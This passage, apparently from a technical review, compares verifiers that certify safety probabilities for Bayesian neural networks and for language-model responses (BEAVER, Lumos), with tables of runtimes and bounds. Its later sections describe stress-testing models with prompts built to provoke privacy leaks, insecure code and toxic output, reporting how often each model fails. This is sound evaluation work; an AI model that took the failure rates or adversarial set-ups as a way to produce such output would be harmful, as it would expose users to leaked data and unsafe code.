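With *N* boxes, the full inclusion–exclusion formula can have 2^*N* − 1 terms, which is 31 for five boxes, 1,023 for ten, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁸ for 60. Each term is easy to compute because the overlap of any group of boxes is itself a box, but there are soon too many to compute. Even the shortcut takes a lot of computation when there are many boxes, since 10,000 boxes take 10,000 verifier calls but form about 50 million pairs.

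Wicker and colleagues (2023) consider rejecting overlapping boxes or designing the draws so that no boxes overlap, but they warn that this also takes a lot of computation with many boxes and weights. Rejection would also leave few boxes, because with 1,000 weights and a half-width of three standard deviations, about 98% of pairs of boxes around random draws overlap, though the shared region has far less mass than either box (author's calculation). Cutting the shared region out of one box doesn't solve the problem, because the remainder is usually not a box.

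Overlaps are less of a problem when the boxes are wide enough that only a few are needed. If one box has a mass of 0.98, the others together can add at most 0.02, so the user can report 0.98 as the lower bound without computing any overlaps.

With IBP, the algorithm propagates each box and then computes its mass, so for disjoint boxes the total running time is the sum of the times for these two steps. The 2023 paper instead gives the total as the number of draws times the number of weights times the time for one propagation. This formula is a valid upper limit, but for a network with 100,000 weights it is too high by a factor of tens of thousands.

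### IBP and LBP on the aircraft test

In 2020, Wicker and colleagues timed both verifiers on a collision-avoidance network with four inputs and one hidden layer of 512 nodes. Property 1 requires "descend" to be the top-scoring advice throughout a region of encounters, and Property 3 requires that it never be the top-scoring advice in a region. Properties 2 and 4 are the corresponding requirements for "climb".

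| Property | Draws | IBP bound | IBP time | LBP bound | LBP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| 2 | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| 3 | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| 4 | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

The error in the 2020 code inflates these probabilities, so they aren't reliable as certified bounds. The timings are still valid because the error doesn't affect bound propagation. But a corrected program might take longer, since it would also have to account for overlaps among thousands of boxes.

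The time per draw is almost constant, at about 0.013 seconds for IBP and 0.07 seconds for LBP. This agrees with the paper's statement that computation time grows linearly with the number of draws.

Both verifiers had the same number of draws, so LBP used more than five times as much computing time. In the 723 seconds that LBP took on property 1, IBP could have tested about 55,800 boxes instead of 10,500. Even if the bounds were correct, the table couldn't show which verifier does better in equal time. For properties 3 and 4, the published bounds are the same to four decimal places, so LBP's extra time didn't visibly tighten them.

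### How many steps PIE takes

Batten and colleagues found that PIE needed eight expansion steps on the MNIST networks to produce a meaningful bound, because the first few boxes are too narrow to contain much probability mass. The bound reached its maximum within 13 steps.

A larger starting width would save steps, but it would make the later steps coarser and require the user to search for a good width, as Batten and colleagues note.

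Binary search could save calls without making the steps coarser. PIE stops only when a test fails, so a draw whose box passes 13 tests takes 14 calls. A binary search over 15 possible widths would take four. It tests the eighth width first, then the twelfth if that passes or the fourth if it fails, and keeps halving the remaining range. With IBP, this gives the same box as PIE, because any smaller box inside one that passes also passes. With LBP, the search may end at a different width, but the certificate is still valid.

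GIE also computes a gradient for each draw. Batten and colleagues measured the extra running time as follows:

| Network | Extra time for gradients |
|---|---|
| 1x128 | 3.3% |
| 1x256 | 2.5% |
| 1x512 | 1.4% |
| 2x50 | 2.3% |
| 2x150 | 0.4% |
| 2x256 | 0.8% |
| 2x512 | 0.6% |
| 2x1024 | 0.2% |
| CIFAR10 CNN | 0.5% |

The paper's appendix attributes this overhead to PIE, but in its printed algorithms only GIE uses gradients. The percentage tends to fall as networks grow because LBP time grows faster than gradient time. The overhead is so small that giving PIE and GIE the same number of verifier calls is almost the same as giving them equal time.

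### Running times in the 2023 experiments

Wicker and colleagues (2023) report average times for a wider range of tasks:

| Task | Boxes | What they bounded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | P_safe, from below and above | 0.544 s per region |
| Power plant output | 10 | P_safe, from one side | 1.484 s |
| Concrete strength | 10 | P_safe, from one side | 1.718 s |
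| MNIST, 128 hidden nodes | 5 | averaged prediction | 24.8 s per image |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 3 | averaged prediction | 34.2 s per image |

Because some of this paper's bounds don't fit its stated settings, the number of boxes behind each time is uncertain.

Short computation times add up when there are many specifications. The aircraft study covered 1.8 million regions, which would have taken an estimated 11.3 days to process one after another. Running them in parallel on a machine with four graphics processors and four 24-core processors cut this to 61 hours, a speedup of about 4.5 times.

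Computing the bounds for the same aircraft task took only 0.073 seconds with a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior. Wicker and colleagues explain that each box is a single weight vector in this case, so no boxes overlap and the program can skip the correction. If that accounts for the whole difference, the correction took up most of the 0.544 seconds. The correction might also help explain why the power plant and concrete networks took longer than the aircraft networks despite using IBP instead of LBP, since ten boxes can have far more overlaps than five.

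In the later version of the paper, Wicker and colleagues found that the Monte Carlo posterior needed many more samples to reach a high bound, because each sample covers a small, fixed amount of mass. With a normal posterior, widening a box can increase the mass it covers without more samples, as long as the box still passes.

Larger networks also gave looser results. On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues compared the largest input change they could certify as safe with the smallest they could certify as unsafe. The gap between the two widened as they added layers or nodes. With more layers, it widened mostly because the smallest change they could certify as unsafe grew.

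A certifiable network may also be less accurate. With standard training, the traffic-sign network reached 98% accuracy, but Wicker and colleagues couldn't certify any of the images they tested. With training designed for robustness, they certified the averaged prediction for 53.8% of 250 images, but accuracy fell to 72%, which they consider too low for deployment.

### Equal cost or equal bound

There are two fair ways to compare methods. One gives each method the same amount of computation and asks which reaches the higher bound. The other sets a required bound and asks which method reaches it with less computation. They can favour different methods, as in this invented example:

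| Computing time | Bound from method A | Bound from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.70 | 0 |
| 60 s | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 300 s | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Method A is better with a time limit of 60 seconds, but method B is better if the application requires a bound of 0.95, because only method B reaches that bound within 300 seconds. Method A could be a set of static boxes with a well-chosen width, and method B an expansion method that starts with narrow boxes.

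Which method is better depends on the time limit or the bound required. In 300 seconds, method B gives the higher bound, but method A reaches a bound of 0.85 faster. Reporting the bounds at several times, as in the table, lets readers compare the methods for their own time limit and required bound.

Batten and colleagues compared the methods at equal computing time, so their results don't show how long each method would need to reach a given bound, such as 0.95. The aircraft test fixes the number of draws instead, so the methods can differ in both computing time and the bound they reach.

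### Tuning, hardware and units

Tuning can take more computation than the final run. If a user tries ten widths for the static boxes on one image and reports the best result, the total computation is that of ten runs. If the user instead tries the ten widths on 50 images and applies the best one to 10,000 others, tuning adds only 5%. Batten and colleagues tuned the static boxes by grid search but don't say whether the search counted toward the limit on calls. GIE's gradient scaling factor also needs tuning.

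Every box that passes during tuning is a valid certificate for its image, so the user can keep the best box for each image from all the widths tried. A static-box method that does this is close to PIE.

Each unit of cost leaves something out:

- Draws are easy to count, but PIE may make 14 verifier calls on a draw where the static-box method makes one.
- Verifier calls don't depend on the computer, but they hide the fivefold difference between IBP and LBP. They also leave out gradients and overlaps.
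- Seconds include everything, but they depend on the hardware and the quality of the code.

The published times can't be compared directly because the hardware differs too much. The 2020 experiments ran on two 24-core Intel processors, while Batten and colleagues used one 32-core AMD processor. The 2023 paper and its later version used different processors again, along with different graphics cards.

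Elapsed time also differs from total computation when a machine has many processors. With 60 processors, a static-box method can test 60 boxes in the time of one call. PIE needs the result at one width before trying the next, so a draw that needs 14 calls takes 14 times as long as one call, though different draws can run in parallel. A user with a deadline needs to know the elapsed time, while one who pays by the processor-hour needs to know the total computation.

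### When more computation can't change the decision

Wicker and colleagues call a network safe with probability at least η, a level the user chooses, if P_safe is at least η. The network passes once its certified lower bound reaches η, and tightening the bound further can't change that result. It fails if a certified upper bound falls below η.

The 2023 aircraft study used thresholds of 0.98 for safe and 0.05 for unsafe, so raising a lower bound from 0.985 to 0.999 would not have changed any verdict. If we take the published counts at face value, only about 107,000 regions remained undecided, so further computation should go to them. Rerunning them one at a time, at 0.544 seconds each, would take about 16 hours, compared with 11.3 days for the full set.

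However, more computation can't settle every undecided region. If a region's P_safe is 0.6, no correct lower bound can exceed 0.98 and no correct upper bound can fall below 0.05, so the region will stay undecided however long the program runs. A tighter interval can only show that its P_safe lies between 0.05 and 0.98.

A verifier can also cap the certified bound below P_safe. With IBP, the bound can't exceed the probability that IBP accepts a single drawn network. If a user tests 50 drawn networks and IBP accepts only 20, that probability is below about 0.53 with 95% confidence. Using more or larger boxes is then very unlikely to raise the bound to 0.9, so a tighter verifier would be a better choice.

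For a Monte Carlo posterior, the program can calculate exactly how high the bound can still go. Suppose the posterior consists of 500 equally likely weight vectors and the requirement is 0.9. The program can stop with a pass as soon as the verifier has accepted 450 vectors. After 51 rejections, the verifier can accept at most 449, so the bound can't exceed 0.898. More time with the same verifier won't help, but a tighter verifier might still accept some of the 51.

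## Bounds on the responses of language models

One run of a language model, called a forward pass, gives the exact probability of every possible next token, so a verifier can find the probability of any response to a fixed prompt by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without bound propagation. The difficulty is the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10¹⁶⁵ responses that are 32 tokens long.

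The specification here is an automatic check that passes or fails each complete response, such as a list of forbidden words, a code scanner or a classifier. The safety probability of one prompt is the total probability of the responses that pass:

P(prompt) = Σ μ(*y*), over all responses *y* that pass the check

where μ(*y*) is the probability that the model produces *y*.

### Searching the tree of partial responses

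All possible responses form a tree. The empty response is the root, and each branch adds one token until the response ends or reaches a length limit. BEAVER, the verifier of Wadhwa and colleagues, explores a small part of this tree by a form of branch and bound:

1. Start with the empty response, which has probability 1, and mark it unresolved.
2. Pick the most probable unresolved response.
3. If it is incomplete, run the model on it once and replace it with its one-token extensions. If it is complete, apply the check and add its probability to the passing or failing total.
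4. Set the lower bound L to the passing total and the upper bound U to 1 minus the failing total.
5. Stop when no unresolved response has a probability above a chosen tolerance, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

Suppose the responses that have passed have a total probability of 0.6, those that have failed 0.1, and those still unresolved 0.3. The lower bound is then 0.6 and the upper bound 0.9. If BEAVER finds that unresolved responses with a total probability of 0.2 also pass, the lower bound rises to 0.8 and the upper bound stays at 0.9. Different branches never share a response, so BEAVER can add their probabilities without the overlap corrections that boxes of weights require.

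If a partial response fails a check and later text can't undo the failure, BEAVER counts all its continuations as failures too. In a small example by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model answers a request to list files, and any response that contains one of three forbidden strings fails. Testing only complete responses takes eight forward passes and gives a lower bound of 0.58 and an upper bound of 0.91. Testing partial responses takes five passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

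A response that is harmless so far can still fail later, so only complete responses can raise the lower bound.

To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and limits the number of unresolved responses it stores. It treats everything it discards as possibly passing, so the upper bound stays valid.

### Two ways to use samples

Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a baseline that draws complete responses at random. The baseline adds the exact probability of each distinct response to the passing or failing total, so it is sound too. Repeated responses add nothing to either total, but every draw takes one forward pass per token.

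Ordinary sampling instead computes a confidence interval from the number of these draws that pass. Which approach gives the higher lower bound depends on how the model spreads its probability over responses. If a single passing response has a probability of 0.9, the baseline certifies 0.9 after drawing it once, while the exact binomial method gives only 0.05 at 95% confidence. If the model instead has ten billion equally likely responses and all of 500 draws pass, the baseline certifies at most 0.00000005, while the exact binomial method gives 0.994.

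### What the optimality theorem covers

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER reaches any given tolerance in the fewest forward passes possible for a verifier that starts from the empty response and extends one incomplete response per pass. To reach a tolerance of 0.001, any such verifier must extend every incomplete response whose probability is above 0.001. BEAVER extends exactly these, because it always extends the most probable unresolved response next, and a response is never more probable than its own beginning.

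The theorem also applies when the search stops early. After any number of passes, the most probable incomplete response that BEAVER hasn't extended is no more probable than the one any rival leaves unextended.

Neither statement implies that BEAVER has the narrowest interval at every budget. Suppose the first pass gives two partial responses, A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. A has a hundred equally likely next tokens, none of which ends the response. B always ends at the next token, and the finished response meets the requirement. BEAVER uses its second pass on A, which leaves the bounds at 0 and 1. A method that extended B instead would have bounds of 0.4 and 1. BEAVER reaches the same bounds with a third pass, when it extends B.

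As with the hull method, the tolerance doesn't limit the interval's width. In the file-listing example, the tolerance was 0.08, but the probabilities of the unresolved responses added up to 0.33. The minimum number of passes applies only when the verifier tests complete responses, so testing partial ones could reduce eight passes to five.

### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks with 300 prompts each. Each prompt combines an ordinary test request with instructions meant to provoke a failure. A response fails the privacy task if it contains one of 3,294 leaked email addresses, the code task if a scanner finds an insecure pattern, and the toxicity task if a classifier scores any part of it, from the first token on, at 0.5 or more.

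For the privacy task, the budget was 500 forward passes per prompt, with a tolerance of 0.01 and responses of up to 16 tokens. For the other tasks, it was 2,500 passes, with a tolerance of 0.001 and up to 32 tokens. A prompt counts as risky if its upper bound is below 0.9, meaning that more than 10% of the response probability provably fails. It counts as safe if its lower bound is at least 0.9. The table gives BEAVER's counts of risky, safe and undecided prompts, in that order.

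| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On privacy, where responses are short, BEAVER needed 15 to 26 passes per prompt and left intervals 0.004 to 0.043 wide on average. The baseline reached almost the same verdicts but used about 13 times as many passes. On code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts as the baseline with two-thirds as many passes.

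The abstract's figure of up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the baseline comes from the toxicity task, where BEAVER also used 4.4 times fewer passes. The ratio of risky prompts ranged from 5.4 for Gemma-3-12B to 23 for Qwen3-30B, on which the baseline certified only four prompts as risky.

| Model | BEAVER: lower | BEAVER: upper | Baseline: lower | Baseline: upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 | 0.908 | 0.654 | 0.997 |
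| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 | 0.317 | 0.020 | 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 | 0.394 | 0.002 | 0.977 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.566 | 0.786 | 0.552 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 | 0.237 | 0.011 | 0.972 |

BEAVER's upper bounds are far lower than the baseline's, but its lower bounds are at most 0.03 higher. Much of the difference in upper bounds probably comes from testing partial responses. When BEAVER finds a toxic opening, it subtracts the probability of every continuation from the upper bound, while the baseline subtracts only the probability of the one complete response it drew. A baseline that also tested partial responses would be a fairer test of the search order. On code, BEAVER improved the lower bound more. On the first 50 prompts, its mean lower bound was 0.48 for both Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, compared with 0.37 and 0.36 for the baseline.

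The factor of 7.6 also doesn't apply to ordinary sampling. A budget of 2,500 passes allows 78 responses of 32 tokens, and 13 failures among them are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that more than 10% of responses fail (author's calculation). Gemma-3-12B fails with a probability of at least 68% on an average toxicity prompt, and 78 responses to a prompt with that failure rate would include about 53 failures. Counting failures would therefore identify most of the risky prompts that the baseline missed, with a small chance of error on each prompt.

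### Time, tolerance and search order

BEAVER averaged 3.5 seconds per privacy prompt, 133 seconds per code prompt and 123 seconds per toxicity prompt when running 32 prompts at once. It finished all 300 prompts of a task within 25 minutes on one H100 graphics processor, or two for the 70-billion-parameter model. Forward passes took 90% of the time on code, but on toxicity the classifier took 73%, because BEAVER ran it on every partial response.

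Lowering the tolerance narrows the intervals slowly. For Qwen3-4B, the mean width and number of passes were as follows:

| Tolerance | Code: width | Code: passes | Toxicity: width | Toxicity: passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

On toxicity, about 50 times as many passes reduced the width by only a third.

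Other search orders can settle more prompts if they run longer. On code with Qwen3-4B, picking unresolved responses at random in proportion to their probability certified 65 prompts as safe, and a rule that favours branches where failures have appeared certified 73. BEAVER's rule certified 54 but used about a quarter fewer passes. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the computation needed to reach a tolerance, not the number of prompts settled.

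### From single prompts to a distribution

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to other prompts. To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw them at random from a stated distribution, bound each one's failure probability with BEAVER, and count a prompt as risky if that probability is shown to be above 10%. They then apply the exact binomial method to the number of risky prompts. For Llama-3.3-70B on toxicity, 279 of 300 prompts were risky, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.895 to 0.956. So, with 95% confidence, at least 89.5% of the prompts in this distribution are risky.

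The bound for each prompt is certain, but the claim about the distribution of prompts is statistical. The interval's upper end limits only the share of prompts that BEAVER would certify as risky. The true share of risky prompts could be higher, because some of the undecided prompts may also be risky.

The same bounds can limit the overall safety probability, where both the prompt and the response are random. The 300 lower bounds for Qwen3-4B on toxicity average 0.684. Subtracting 0.071 for sampling error gives a statistical lower bound of 0.61 at 95% confidence (author's calculation, using Hoeffding's inequality).

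If a user needs only the overall probability, drawing one response for each random prompt and counting how many pass takes less computation than BEAVER. If 240 of 300 pass, the statistical lower bound is about 0.76. But BEAVER can show how many prompts have a failure probability above 10%, which a user can't learn from one response per prompt.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for certification by counting. The user describes prompts as a graph. For example, the nodes can be questions, with links between related ones, so that a random path through the graph becomes a conversation. The program draws independent prompts, runs the model and computes a confidence interval. This also works for models that process images. Chaudhary and colleagues found with high confidence that Qwen-VL gives safe driving advice at most 10% of the time in scenarios with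 right turns in the rain. Earlier certifiers of this kind covered fairness, reading comprehension, long conversations and the choice of software tools.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary and colleagues argue that statistical certification provides the "strongest attainable guarantees" for real deployments. The claim is reasonable for a model that users can reach only through an interface that hides its token probabilities, since BEAVER needs them. It is too strong for models with public weights, and *Lumos* can call BEAVER to obtain a proven bound for each prompt. Combining the two, they report with 95% confidence that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. The BEAVER study's corresponding figure for Qwen3-4B is 45%, but that is the share of prompts with a failure probability above 10%, so the two figures don't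 conflict.

### Failures too rare to sample

A well-trained model may fail so rarely that neither counting nor BEAVER finds a failure. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same tree specifically for harmful responses. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction associated with harm. The search favours partial responses that are fairly probable and whose activations point in this direction. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds fewer harmful responses, but the probability of each one it finds is still exact.

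The total is a certified lower bound on the probability of harm, so 1 minus the total is a certified upper bound on the safety probability. The method gives no lower bound above 0 on the safety probability, so it can never certify a prompt as safe.

Nazeri and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 14 billion parameters under 40 combinations of prompt and settings, with a budget of 1,000 tokens each. Their lower bound on the probability of harm was above zero in 38 cases, while ordinary sampling found no failures and gave a lower bound of zero every time. The largest bound was about 0.0000013. This proves that harmful output is possible, but the safety probability could still be as high as 0.9999987. If the harm probability were no higher than that bound, finding a harmful response by ordinary sampling would take around a million draws. Confidence intervals from the same budgets gave upper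 limits on the harm probability of between 0.04 and 0.28, which are more useful to someone who wants reassurance.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 code prompts and 50 toxicity prompts, using two models. BEAVER certified more prompts as risky in all four comparisons. The gap was small on toxicity with Qwen3-4B (8 prompts to 6) and large with Gemma-3-12B (47 to 20).

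These prompts often produce failures, so the test doesn't cover the rare failures that Nazeri and colleagues were looking for. With its tolerance set to 0.001, BEAVER never extends a partial response with a probability below 0.001, so it would normally miss a failure with a probability of one in a million.

### Long responses

All of BEAVER's results are for responses of at most 32 tokens, about two sentences. Longer responses are much harder to bound because the model's probability is spread over more possible responses. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this spread with the branching factor *B*, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. A balanced tree has *B*^*N* equally likely responses of length *N*. If *B* is 1.2, there are about 340 responses of 32 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.003, which BEAVER can resolve. At 500 tokens, there are about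 4 × 10³⁹, and no search can cover a measurable share of them.

The branching factor depends on training. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), alignment tuning, which trains a model to behave as its developers intend, concentrates probability sharply near the start of a response. This helps a verifier there, but even slight branching at each later step multiplies over hundreds of tokens.

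Longer responses loosen the lower bound more than the upper bound. The upper bound falls as soon as a response's opening fails, because every continuation then fails too, but the lower bound rises only when a passing response is complete. Wadhwa and colleagues found this problem in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. For one such model, 301 sampled chains of reasoning on the toxicity task ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers that followed as safe. A refusal can be worded in many ways, each too improbable for BEAVER to resolve.

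BEAVER treats a response that reaches the length limit as complete, so a lower bound of 0.95 for 32 tokens doesn't cover a failure at token 33. If later tokens can't undo a failure, an upper bound for 32 tokens also holds for longer responses, because allowing more tokens can't raise the probability of safety.

The width of the bounds also depends on the sampling settings. For Qwen3-4B on code, the mean interval width was 0.25 at the model's full randomness (a temperature of 1) and 0.01 under a typical setting that favours probable tokens. The number of prompts certified safe rose from 53 to 189. But the second setting also changes the safety probability being bounded, so the two sets of bounds aren't comparable.

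### What the check misses

A certified bound is only a bound on passing the chosen check. If harmful responses can slip through, the probability of a truly harmless response satisfies

P(harmless) ≥ P(passes) − P(passes but is harmful)

A certified lower bound of 0.95 drops to 0.92 if 3% of all responses are harmful but judged safe. Estimating that 3% usually requires people to read a random sample of responses, which makes the final bound statistical. Safe responses judged harmful can only make the lower bound too cautious.

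The check's settings can change the verdicts considerably. When Wadhwa and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 in an earlier experiment with 318 toxicity prompts, the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201, though each verdict was correct for the threshold used.

Incomplete text can also pass a safety check because the unsafe part has not been written yet. Among the reasoning chains in which one model drafted code that passed the scanner, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 49%. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

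On the code task, BEAVER's shortcut for failing openings depends on later code never removing a match. If later code sometimes does, the upper bound could be too low, but the lower bound would still hold.

Token probabilities also vary slightly between runs on the same hardware. Two identical runs of BEAVER gave different verdicts for three to six of 300 prompts. A bound therefore needs to cross 0.9 by a margin, as it does to allow for rounding errors.
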